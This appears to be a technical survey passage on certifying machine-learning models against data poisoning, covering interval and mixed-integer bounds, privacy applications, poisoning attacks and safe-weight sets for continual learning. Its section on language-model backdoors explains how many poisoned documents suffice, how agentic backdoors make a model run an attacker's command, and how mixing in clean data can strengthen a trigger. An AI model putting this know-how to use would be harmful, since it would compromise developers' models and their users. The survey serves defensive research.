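A backdoor certificate has to cover poisoned weights and a manipulated test input at once. On the retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues allowed the same maximum change ε per pixel in training and at test time. Even with no poisoning, a test-time change of ε = 0.009 alone pushed the certified accuracy below 50%, which is worse than guessing between two classes. They note that a tighter verifier at test time could improve the result. The certificate also covers only faint triggers, since 0.009 is about two grey levels.

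In FullCert, Lorenz and colleagues make this joint guarantee the main goal. They certify a prediction if every parameter vector in the computed box V gives the right class for every permitted version of the test input.

Separate certificates for poisoning and for test-time changes do not guarantee robustness to both at once. Suppose a model predicts "positive" if its score θx is above 0.38, clean training gives θ = 0.5, and poisoning can move θ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The test input is x = 1, and the adversary can change it by 0.1. Poisoning alone lowers the score to 0.4 at worst, and changing the input alone lowers it to 0.45, so both certificates hold. Together they can lower it to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which changes the prediction.

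FullCert multiplies weight intervals by input intervals during both training and prediction. Standard deep-learning libraries expect single numbers, so Lorenz and colleagues wrote a library, BoundFlow, for training with intervals. They demonstrate the method on two datasets and describe it as the first deterministic certifier against attacks on both training and test data. They cite an earlier probabilistic method that used 100 black-and-white digits and guaranteed a prediction against changes to two pixels in total across the training images and the test image. FullCert allows a small change to every pixel.

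### Private predictions and deleted data

The same boxes can also protect the privacy of people in the training data. Differential privacy limits how much an output reveals about any one person. Under a privacy budget B, changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^B, so a smaller B gives stronger privacy.

One way to achieve this is to add noise to predictions. Suppose a model answers 0 or 1, and the provider adds random noise to the answer and releases 1 if the result is above 0.5. If the provider knows nothing about how stable the answer is, it must assume that one person's data could flip it, and it usually adds Laplace noise of scale 1/B. With B = 1, this noise flips the released answer about 30% of the time.

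Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, use AGT to show that many answers are more stable than this. If an answer stays the same whichever n training examples someone replaces, noise from a Cauchy distribution of scale

(6/B) · e^(−Bn/6)

is enough. With B = 1, this noise flips the answer about 25% of the time for n = 15, but only 2.6% of the time for n = 30. A loose box makes the answers noisier than necessary but does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

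The experiments covered synthetic clusters, the retinal scans and film reviews. For the reviews, the model classified embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the language model GPT-2 computes to represent a text. Accuracy stayed close to the noise-free model's at privacy budgets up to ten times smaller than the usual noise needs. In some cases accuracy rose by more than 25%. The gains were largest where the classes were well separated or the dataset was large. For inputs near the decision boundary, a small change to the data may change the answer, so the method cannot reduce the noise.

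A box that covers the removal of up to n examples is also useful when people ask a company to delete their data. Some systems split the data among several models so that a request affects only one, but that model goes offline while it is retrained. An attacker could shut down the system by sending deletion requests that affect every model. Wicker and colleagues propose letting a model with up to n pending requests keep answering any query for which AGT certifies that retraining would not change the answer. Sosnin and colleagues describe this as a potential application. The certificate covers only the predicted class, so the weights and any confidence scores could still depend on the deleted data.

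### Private regression and private training

The method for private predictions applied only to classification. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, extend it to regression. Using data on California house prices, they isolated the effect of batch size by training a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons for 330 steps at every batch size. The certified sensitivity, which sets the amount of noise, peaked near 6 with batches of 250 and near 0.4 with batches of 4,000. With all 16,512 training records in each batch, it was close to zero. Without a certificate, the noise would have to cover the whole output range, which is 10 on the same scale.

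At a privacy budget of 1, noise based on the certificate gave an error 4.5 times lower than noise based on the output range. Under a slightly weaker definition of privacy that allows a small probability of failure, the error was over 30 times lower. But methods that divide the data among several models were more accurate.

Ghitu and Wicker also use the boxes to release the model itself. They train normally, bound how far a change in the data could have moved the parameters, and add noise in proportion to that bound. The noise grows with the number of parameters, so they certify very small models. One with 45 parameters distinguishes five handwritten digits, and another with nine classifies film reviews from embeddings.

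Under the strict definition of privacy, these models matched the accuracy of non-private ones at privacy budgets of 15 for the digits and 5 for the reviews. A budget of 15 gives hardly any protection, because it lets one person's data change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than three million. When both methods used the same training settings and simple privacy accounting, the new one often beat the standard one, which adds noise at every training step. A carefully tuned version of the standard method did best in all the digit and review tests.

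### Generalisation bounds

In the most recent use, published in October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker bounded the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on training data and on new data. A single box for a budget of the whole dataset gives a valid bound, and boxes for smaller budgets can tighten it. The classifiers were small networks, each trained on 500 examples. For images, they separated animals from vehicles using features from ResNet-18, an established image network. For text, they separated hateful from other Twitter posts using embeddings from the language models Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

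Computing the bounds for 100 budgets took between two and four seconds. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than those of other sound methods and competitive with numerical estimates that carry no guarantee. For the image classifier, the bounds loosened as the number of hidden layers increased from one to five.

The box is finite even when an adversary can replace the entire dataset, because the training settings limit how far each weight can move. The learning rate is 0.05, and clipping keeps every entry of the gradient between −0.1 and 0.1, so a weight moves by at most 0.005 per step. After 100 steps, it is within 0.5 of its starting value. This limit makes the certificate possible but also restricts what the classifier can learn.

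The certificate covers only the classifier, which has 16 hidden neurons and sits on top of a frozen language model with a billion or more parameters. It does not cover poisoning of the language model's own training data.

### When the bounds are useful

The successful experiments have similar settings.

| Task | Part trained with bounds | Examples per step | Length of training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
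| Household power | One hidden layer of 50 | 10,000 | About 205 steps | A number |
| Retinal scans | Dense layers | 6,000 | Two passes | Two classes |
| Steering | Dense layers | 10,000 | Two passes | A number |
| Handwritten digits | Model on 32 features | 60,000 | Three steps | Ten classes |
| House prices | One hidden layer of 64 | Up to 16,512 | 330 steps | A number |
| Hateful posts | One hidden layer of 16 | At most 500 | Mostly 100 steps | Two classes |

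Digit classification is the only ten-class problem here, and Sosnin and colleagues made large concessions to get a useful bound. They reduced each image from 784 pixels to 32 features, put the whole dataset in every batch, and trained for only three steps with a learning rate of 5.

Some of these conditions make poisoning itself harder. A large batch dilutes each altered example, and freezing most of a network leaves the adversary fewer weights to influence. Other conditions, such as fewer classes and shorter training runs, mainly make the computed bounds tighter. Intervals for a ten-class loss are loose whether or not ten-class models are easier to poison, and the box that bounds the parameters can keep widening over a long run even when the reachable parameters stay close together.

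## Exact solutions and attacks as tests of the bounds

An outer bound V proves that training cannot return certain parameters. An attack proves something about a single point: if training on a permitted dataset D̃ returns θ, then θ belongs to R. Together they enclose the best result the adversary can achieve:

J(M(D̃)) ≤ max over D′ in T(D) of J(M(D′)) ≤ max over θ in V of J(θ).

With one flip allowed in the ten-label example, interval arithmetic shows that θ cannot fall below 0.40, and turning a 1 into a 0 gives 0.45. The lowest reachable value therefore lies between 0.40 and 0.45. A better attack or a tighter bound could narrow this gap, but its size doesn't show which of them is at fault. (Here it is the bound.)

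Comparing an attack with a certified bound is valid only if the attack satisfies the certificate's assumptions, including the seed, the data order and the way of counting the budget. An attacker who retrains with another seed finds a point in a different reachable set R.

### Solving one training step exactly

MIBP-Cert, which Lorenz and colleagues introduced after FullCert, treats each training step as an optimisation problem. The variables are the perturbed data, the current parameters, the value of every neuron, the gradients and the updated parameters, and the training equations link them. A solver finds the minimum and maximum of each updated parameter, so it must solve 2m problems per step for a model with m parameters. These bounds form a box, which is the starting point for the next step.

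The problems are mixed-integer because each ReLU needs a yes-or-no variable for whether the neuron is active, and bilinear because unknown weights multiply unknown inputs.

The old parameter and its gradient appear in the same problem, so the solver keeps the dependence between them, which intervals lose. In the second step of the ten-label example, intervals give [0.40, 0.65], while an exact solution gives [0.45, 0.60]. A box computed exactly can even shrink during training.

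Lorenz and colleagues tested the method on half-moons with 100 training points, where the adversary could move every point by up to ε in each coordinate. The table shows certified accuracy.

| ε | AGT | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

Intervals are good enough for tiny changes, and the exact steps are worth using only at the largest ε. On breast cancer diagnoses with 30 features, the exact steps raised certified accuracy from FullCert's 83% to 94% at ε = 0.001, and from 38% to 51% at ε = 0.01.

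Lorenz and colleagues also report much steadier results across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.06 at ε = 0.01 against 11.2 for FullCert. The units probably differ, because with 200 test points the accuracy of each run is a multiple of 0.5%, so runs averaging 81.4% must have a standard deviation of at least 0.15 percentage points. If 0.06 means 6 percentage points, the runs vary about half as much as FullCert's.

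The constraints can also describe ordinary data errors. In a health survey of 714 people over 50, some respondents had not answered the questions on mental health. The method certified that 98.6% of the model's predictions would stay the same whatever valid values the missing answers took. It certified 91.5% when respondents could have overrated their mental health by one level. The method is incomplete, so it has only failed to rule out changes to the other 8.5%, though Lorenz and colleagues write that overrating can alter them.

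This precision takes much more computing time. On half-moons at ε = 0.0001, one pass over the data took 19 seconds for a network with only 102 parameters, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for the interval methods. In a separate timing test, widening the layers to go from 27 parameters to 152 increased the time per pass from 0.75 to 27.7 seconds.

### What a box forgets between steps

Even when every step is exact, passing only a box to the next step loses the relations among the parameters and the record of which examples the adversary has already changed. Take the earlier version of the ten-label example with two batches of five, and suppose that each batch contains both labels. Training returns 0.25m₁ + 0.5m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the mean labels of the batches. One flip in the whole dataset moves the result by at most 0.10, which happens when the flip is in the second batch. A method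 that solves each step separately has to allow one flip in each batch, which gives 0.15.

In the 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues measured this loss on their ten-parameter half-moons classifier by solving several of its 14 training steps together before reducing the result to a box.

| Steps solved together | Total width of the final box | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 79.0 | 15 hours |
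| 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| 7 | 65.1 | 19 hours |
| 14 (all) | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving seven steps together gave a wider box than solving five, probably because the solver reached its one-hour limit on some subproblems. The full problem was faster to solve than any of the partial ones except the single steps, likely because it starts from known initial weights, whereas each later window starts from a box.

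They also simplified the full problem in two ways to see which part matters. The first replaced every product of unknowns with linear inequalities but kept the yes-or-no variables, which widened the box only from 15.3 to 16.6. The second kept the products but let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which widened the box to 201.9. An adversary with a budget of one flip can then partly flip many labels and choose the most useful mixture.

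With 128 training labels and at most one flip, there are only 129 possible datasets, so Sosnin and colleagues could train on all of them and obtain R itself. Even the exact box around R failed to certify a few points that all 129 models classify the same way, because the box includes parameter combinations that no single flip produces.

A polytope can exclude some of these combinations because the solver bounds weighted sums of parameters as well as the parameters themselves. In the earlier example with two sets of ten labels and a single flip between them, the smallest box contains the unreachable pair (0.45, 0.45), so it cannot be used to certify that the sum of the two parameters never falls below 0.95. Adding the exact lower limit on the sum, 0.975, removes that pair and completes the proof.

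### All of training in one problem

The 2026 method of Sosnin and colleagues puts the changes to the data, every training step and the final test into one mixed-integer program. Each training example i has a variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the adversary changes the example and 0 otherwise. For bounded changes to the inputs, the constraints are

Σ sᵢ ≤ n and xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ.

The second constraint forces x̃ᵢ to equal xᵢ if sᵢ = 0 and lets each feature move by up to ε if sᵢ = 1. The same x̃ᵢ appears in every step that uses example i, so the adversary has to choose one dataset for all of training, and n is the number of changes across the whole dataset.

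The program contains a separate copy of the parameters for each step, and the gradient formulas and the SGD update link each copy to the next. A ReLU with input u and output z needs a yes-or-no variable a and limits L ≤ u ≤ U, where L is at most 0 and U is at least 0:

z ≥ u, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u − L(1 − a), z ≤ Ua.

If a = 1, these constraints force z = u, and if a = 0, they force z = 0. The limits L and U can come from AGT, so the exact method can start from the loose method's bounds. Each test example has a yes-or-no variable for the predicted class, and the solver maximises the number of wrong predictions.

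Any solution that meets all the constraints contains a permitted dataset and the parameters that training on it produces. It is therefore an attack that anyone can check by retraining.

The certificate comes from an upper limit on the damage. To find one, the solver first relaxes the problem by allowing fractional values for the yes-or-no variables and replacing products with linear inequalities. This can only add solutions, so the maximum of the relaxed problem is an upper limit on the damage in the original. The solver then splits the problem, for example into a case with s₇ = 0 and a case with s₇ = 1, and computes a limit for each. The larger of the two limits holds for the whole problem. The solver can discard a case if its limit is no higher than the damage of an attack already found. The current upper limit for the whole problem is called the dual bound.

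Suppose the solver stops with an attack that causes 6 errors on 40 test examples and a dual bound of 9 errors. The worst-case accuracy is then between 77.5% and 85%. If the attack's error count equals the dual bound, the attack is optimal and the certificate is exact, up to the solver's numerical tolerance.

### How far exact certification reaches

Sosnin and colleagues tried the program on three small datasets, with a limit of one hour per problem. All the models were linear and had about a dozen parameters or fewer.

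On Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, the adversary could replace 8 of 80 training examples. Tighter values for L and U lowered the dual bound faster but hardly helped the solver find attacks. To find attacks, Sosnin and colleagues added a search that swaps a few poisoned examples for clean ones and retrains. This search found strong attacks quickly, which greatly reduced the time needed to prove that an attack was optimal.

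On half-moons with 100 training labels, the solver proved optimality only for budgets of up to five flips. For larger budgets it still returned a valid certificate and an attack, with a gap between them. Its advantage over brute force is smaller than it may seem, because Sosnin and colleagues note that their retraining search can exhaust budgets of about four flips. There are about 4.1 million ways to flip at most four labels and about 79 million ways to flip at most five.

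On the Diabetes dataset, where a model predicts disease progression, the adversary could shift 50 of 320 labels by up to 0.5. The optimal attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. An exact solution was possible at this much larger budget, perhaps because the squared loss needs no binary variables. The adversary's objective was the loss summed over all of training, which depends on the parameters at every step, so a box around the final parameters alone could not bound it.

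Earlier incomplete methods, including AGT and MIBP-Cert, gave a certified accuracy of 0% in these settings, because the datasets were much smaller than those on which AGT had worked. Even when the solver runs out of time, its dual bound is at least as tight as the certificate from the method that supplied L and U.

### Which parameters can poisoned data produce?

For larger models, the evidence has to come from attacks. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) ask whether any poisoned data could make training return a chosen parameter vector w.

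Overwriting the weights of a small digit classifier reduced its accuracy far more than poisoning its training data did. An earlier poisoning attack, which added 3% poisoned data, changed the weights by 74% relative to their original size but reduced accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. Overwriting the weights directly, with a change of at most 50%, reduced accuracy by 24.8 points. Either poisoned data cannot produce the most harmful weights, or the poisoning attack was weak.

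Their analysis assumes that training ends where the average gradient is zero. The adversary adds ρ poisoned examples for every clean one, so training can end at w only if the two groups' average gradients cancel:

g_clean(w) + ρ · g_poison(w) = 0.

In linear regression with squared loss and no limits on the inputs or labels, an example can have a gradient of any size. The adversary can then reach any w with an arbitrarily small share of poisoned data.

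Logistic regression is different. Let t be the score of an example multiplied by its label, which is 1 or −1, so that t is positive if the model classifies the example correctly. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and the inner product of its gradient with w is −t/(1 + eᵗ). This is never below about −0.28. If the clean data have an inner product c greater than 0, they push w back toward zero with strength c, while a poisoned example can push outward with a strength of at most 0.28. Reaching w therefore requires ρ to be at least

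τ = c / 0.28.

For example, take a model with one weight and clean examples that all have x = 1 and label 1. Any negative weight misclassifies every example. For w = −1, c is 0.73 and τ is about 2.6, so the adversary has to add about 2.6 poisoned examples per clean one. For w = −0.1, c is 0.052 and τ is 0.19, although this model makes the same errors. The threshold therefore applies to a single target, and another target that does just as much harm may require far fewer poisoned examples.

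Reaching w = −0.1 with a ratio of 0.19 requires poisoned inputs about 12.8 times as large as the clean ones. If the poisoned inputs can be no larger than the clean ones, the required ratio rises to 1.1.

Lu and colleagues searched for data that cancel the gradient at harmful targets, then retrained from scratch. The targets came from overwriting the weights, and τ is the estimated ratio needed to reach each target. The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points.

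| Model and data | Earlier attack, ρ = 0.03 | Gradient cancelling, ρ = 0.03 | Gradient cancelling, ρ = 1 | Overwriting the weights | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 2.8 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 1.15 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 1.1 | 9.6 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18, photographs | 5.5 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 1.29 |

The earlier attack did far less damage than 3% of poisoned data can do, so much of the gap came from weak attacks. The new attacks also did much of the possible damage well below τ, as expected from the one-weight example. Restricting the poisoned images to the range of the clean ones cut the damage to logistic regression at ρ = 0.03 from 22.8 to 11.3 points.

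For multi-class models and neural networks, the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. The values of τ in the table use the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more indicative. The proven threshold for ten classes is about four times lower.

A network can also have many parameter vectors with zero gradient, and training may end at one other than the target. A run that stops after a few steps may not end at any of them, so τ does not limit the reachable set that AGT bounds for such a run.

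### Imitating a harmful gradient

In some forms of distributed training, participants send gradients instead of data, and a malicious participant can send any vector. A data poisoner can only submit examples, and not every vector is the gradient of an example. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how much this restriction helps the defender. They computed harmful gradients, then searched for images whose gradients were close to the harmful ones.

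When poisoned images made up 1% of each batch, three of four runs with plain SGD diverged. Sending the harmful gradients directly, rather than through images, reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Against Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradients, direct gradients were equally destructive, but poisoned images at 1% of each batch lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%. Poisoned images did less damage when they had to stay close to real photographs.

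AGT's bound for arbitrary insertions allows every gradient entry to reach the clipping limit at once, as if the poisoner controlled the gradient directly. The Adam result suggests that this can greatly overstate a data poisoner's power, though a stronger search might find better images.

Bouaziz and colleagues let the attacker see the current weights and make new images at every step. During a single pass, an adversary who knows the seed and the data order gains nothing from this, since they could simulate training and prepare all the images beforehand. But these runs lasted 50 passes, and a fixed dataset repeats the same images in each pass. AGT's per-batch budget covers an adversary who can change the images between passes, while the exact program of 2026 covers only fixed datasets. The weights from the diverged runs may therefore lie outside the R of a fixed-dataset adversary.

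### Backdoors in language models

No one has computed a useful reachable set for large language model pretraining, so attacks are the only direct evidence of what poisoning can do there. From 72 training runs, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents suffice for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured the increase in perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is, after the trigger. An increase of 50 already means visibly degraded text, and with 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

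Larger models normally train on more text, so opposing effects of model size and data could cancel out. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the result stayed similar. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data.

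However, other behaviours can be harder to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make a computer-operating model run an attacker's command after a trigger. The backdoor had to survive later training on clean data.

In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, or about 100 million tokens. That is about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. At least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13% of test prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for the one with 1.7 billion and 93% for the one with 4 billion. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models were easier to poison for this behaviour. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model, though this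 result comes from a single run.

### Why more clean data may not dilute an attack

In the AGT experiments, spreading a fixed n over a larger batch tightened the bounds. These attacks do not necessarily conflict with that result, because enlarging each batch is different from adding more batches.

The two-weight backdoor model shows the difference. Its score is w₁x + w₂t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present. Let the loss be half the squared difference between score and label, and suppose that the clean data keep w₁ at 1. Since clean examples have t = 0, their gradient with respect to w₂ is zero, and no amount of clean data pushes w₂ back down. Each poisoned example has x = −1, t = 1 and label 1. One such example in a batch of b moves w₂ by

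(α/b)(2 − w₂).

The backdoor works once w₂ exceeds 1. If w₂ starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and batches of 100, this takes 139 poisoned examples, one per batch. The number is the same for a dataset with 20,000 or 20 million clean examples. With batches of 1,000, the attack takes 1,386 poisoned examples.

Larger batches therefore weaken each poisoned step, which is why the AGT bounds tighten. Adding clean batches doesn't weaken the poisoned steps, and it doesn't tighten an AGT bound with a fixed budget per batch, because it gives the adversary more steps to poison.

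In this model, packing many poisoned examples into each batch slightly increases the total the attack needs, from 139 to 150 when each batch of 100 contains 50. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their language-switching experiments and suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. The two-weight model exaggerates how permanent a backdoor is. In their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

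The measurements also differ, because the AGT batch-size experiment bounded the error on ordinary inputs, an error that a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. An attack would contradict a certificate only if it did more damage than the certificate allows, on the same training run and under the same budget.

Clean data can make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and each request for one included the name Michael. After training, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists from the unmodified model, requested with other names or no name, the trained model responded in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael, but not to questions that mentioned other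 names. Training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

Their explanation is that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned data, so training can link the German to the number task, and this link doesn't show up in ordinary questions. The clean lists have the same task without the name, which makes the name the better predictor of German. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data always included as many harmful questions without the trigger as with it, which may be why further clean data made little difference there.

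A minimum number of poisoned examples still seems necessary. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used outdated bird names to make a model adopt a 19th-century persona. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, one model showed the persona in 77% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. That share was 8% with 100 poisoned examples and the same total number of examples.

A developer who tests suspicious data separately may therefore conclude that the data are harmless and then create the backdoor by mixing them with clean data. Similarly, a certified bound computed for the smaller dataset does not carry over to the larger one, because adding clean examples changes both D and the training run.

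## Keeping model updates inside a safe-weight set

Even if a developer can't predict how new data will move a model's weights, they can limit in advance where the weights end up. If every update ends by moving the weights back into a certified safe-weight set Ĥ, the reachable set R lies inside Ĥ whatever the data. This guarantee is the strongest argument for using safe-weight sets against poisoning.

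### Updates that are safe for every dataset

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start with a trained model θ and an update rule, which takes θ and a new dataset D′ and returns a change u(θ, D′) to the weights. Let φ be 1 if the model gets an example of the old task wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The rule is δ-safe if, for every dataset D′,

E[φ(θ + u(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ,

where E is the average over the source of the old task's examples. With δ = 0.1, the updated model must remain at least 90% accurate on the old task.

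This definition does not limit how much data an adversary can poison. An Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) certificate covers up to n altered examples per batch, whereas a δ-safe rule withstands an adversary who writes all of D′. The guarantee also holds when the seed, data order and learning rate vary. It even covers an attacker who sends weight changes directly, as long as the developer controls the last step.

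The dataset D′ may be empty, so an update rule that leaves the model unchanged when there are no data can be δ-safe only if the starting model already meets the limit. If it does, never updating the model is also δ-safe. To allow some learning, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a locally invariant domain (LID), a connected region around θ in which every parameter vector has an expected error of at most δ. Any update rule becomes δ-safe if the developer projects its result onto the LID, which means moving it to the nearest point inside. An approximate projection also works if it lands in the LID.

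### Finding a large box

If one LID contains another, the larger one's best achievable loss on the new task is at least as low, so the aim is to find the largest LID. Searching over all connected regions is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search over boxes and bound the error in each with interval bound propagation (IBP), as in the safety checks for Bayesian networks.

A model with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and current weights (2, 1) gives its single test input, (1, 4), a score of 6. The property requires that this score not be negative. If w₁ and w₂ can move by up to a₁ and a₂ respectively, the lowest score is 6 − a₁ − 4a₂. The largest safe box around the current weights therefore maximises log a₁ + log a₂, which is the logarithm of its area up to a constant, subject to a₁ + 4a₂ ≤ 6.

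The primal-dual method turns the limit into a price λ and works with

log a₁ + log a₂ + λ(6 − a₁ − 4a₂).

The method alternates between changing the widths to increase this expression and adjusting the penalty λ. The penalty on width rises when the box breaks the limit and falls when the box is well within it. (The paper's update equations have both signs reversed from what this requires.) Here λ settles at 1/3, with a₁ = 1/λ = 3 and a₂ = 1/(4λ) = 0.75. The box allows w₁ from −1 to 5 and w₂ from 0.25 to 1.75. The second weight's range is a quarter as wide because that weight has four times the effect on the score.

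For a box, projection is clamping, which replaces any weight outside its interval with the nearest endpoint. If new data push the weights to (4, −3), the score on the test input falls to −8. Clamping changes the weights to (4, 0.25) and raises the score to 5.

In a real network, the search needs a smooth objective, but accuracy jumps whenever a prediction changes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search using the average probability the network assigns to the correct class, then certify the finished box using true accuracy. This final check is essential because the search can stop at a box that slightly violates the limit.

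They also found that the largest box is often less useful than boxes found early in the search, which left the most room for learning. As the search went on, it kept widening the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights that mattered for the next task stayed almost fixed. They therefore save boxes at intervals during the search and later pick the one closest to the proposed weights or the one with the lowest loss on the current batch.

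### Allowing for a finite test sample

The definition concerns expected error, but a developer can only measure error on a sample. For an error between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary correction. With N independent test examples, the box is δ-safe with confidence 1 − β if

worst-case error on the sample + √(ln(1/β) / (2N)) ≤ δ.

Suppose IBP certifies 90% accuracy on 2,000 test examples for every set of weights in a box. For 99% confidence, the correction is √(4.605/4,000), or 3.4 percentage points, so the guaranteed accuracy is 86.6%.

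Hoeffding's inequality applies to a quantity fixed before anyone sees the sample, but an adversary may choose any weights in the box afterwards. The IBP certificate scores each example by the worst case over the whole box. These scores do not depend on which weights the adversary picks, so one application of the inequality covers all the weights in the box.

The box must not depend on the sample, however. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) warns that, in general, choosing a model after seeing the sample invalidates such a proof unless a separate bound covers the choice. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out data, but their published algorithm computes each box on the data that trained the model. A developer who wants the Hoeffding guarantee should certify the finished box on fresh examples.

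Saving several boxes requires a further correction, since the new data will influence which one the developer uses. The standard solution is to divide the permitted failure probability by the number of candidates, as *SIFT* (2026) does for a set of candidate thresholds. The settings for handwritten digits save about ten boxes, which raises the correction in the example from 3.4 to 4.2 points.

### Several tasks in a row

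If a model learns one task after another, each task gets its own box, and later updates must stay in the intersection of all of them. This intersection is also a box. It always contains the current weights, but can only shrink as tasks are added.

A developer who keeps some old data can instead compute a new box around the latest weights that is safe for all earlier tasks together. This lets the weights change somewhat further, but the guarantee then depends on the stored data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues draw 200 examples per task for this step. At that sample size, the Hoeffding correction at 99% confidence is 10.7 percentage points, and accounting for repeated recalculation would make it larger.

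The idea of nested boxes comes from InterContiNet, introduced in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022). InterContiNet needs no projection because it expresses each new weight as the centre of the old interval plus a fraction of its radius. It trains these weights on the new task, then centres an interval on each one, as wide as the old box allows. It shrinks these intervals until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. In one run the model reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task, and a fraction of 95% guaranteed that its accuracy on the training examples would never fall below about 90.5%.

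The table shows average accuracy over five tasks of two digits each, after the model had learned all five. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the new model to match the old model's outputs. Neither method guarantees any level of accuracy on earlier tasks.

| Setting | InterContiNet | EWC | LwF |
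|---|---|---|---|
| Model is told which pair of digits to choose from | 98.9% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Same two labels for every pair | 77.8% | 76.9% | 82.8% |
| All ten digits | 40.7% | 18.9% | 49.4% |

On CIFAR-10 photographs, Wołczyk and colleagues set the guaranteed fraction to only 10%. Even a model with perfect accuracy would then be guaranteed 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes and far worse than guessing between two.

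Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise InterContiNet for accepting any valid box and for numerical instability. The published learning rates for its radii range from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000. On two tasks involving digits, their own method took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, while InterContiNet took 70 seconds and ordinary training took 16.

### How much room the boxes leave

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer on five pairs of handwritten digits, and repeated this with 100 random pairings. When the model was given the identity of the digit pair, every continual-learning method did well. In the two harder settings, accuracy fell with each new task, but the certified method remained competitive, and it retained the first task better than the other methods when all pairs shared the same two labels. InterContiNet's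 boxes tended to collapse, which gives tight guarantees but leaves little room to learn.

The CIFAR-10 experiment certified and updated only a classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-18. The main text describes this classifier as a single linear layer, but the appendix describes it as a small multilayer network. When all tasks shared the same two labels, the certified method was more accurate than the baselines. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the baselines achieved, as expected of a worst-case figure. Learning to distinguish all the classes remained very hard for every method.

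For hate speech, they trained a linear layer on the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, using frozen embeddings from one of five language models. They computed boxes that preserved balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and non-hateful comments, then updated the layer on five other hate-speech datasets. A similar experiment updated an English sentiment classifier on reviews in other languages. In both experiments, the boxes guaranteed a nontrivial accuracy on the original task, and accuracy on the new task was often close to the baseline or above it.

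This comparison doesn't isolate how much the constraint reduces performance. The hate-speech baseline used only the M2-BERT embeddings, and the sentiment baseline used only the Voyage-3 embeddings. A certified classifier with better embeddings could beat the baseline even if the box reduced its performance.

Keeping updates inside a safe box can greatly reduce accuracy on new tasks. In one test on digits, where the model had to recognise all the classes it had seen, accuracy on the second task was only 20% with an ordinary box. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task raised it to 39%, with large variation between runs. When the researchers used some data from the second task to find the weights it needed most and froze the rest, which were 82.5% of all the weights, accuracy was 73%. An adversary who controls that data can make the box less useful, but can't make it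 unsafe if the developer certifies it afterwards on clean, independent examples.

Safe-weight sets are even more restrictive for deep networks. IBP bounds loosen with every layer, so a small interval in an early layer can use up the whole error allowance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that early layers can become effectively frozen while later ones remain free to change. This is probably why all the language-model experiments update only a final linear layer.

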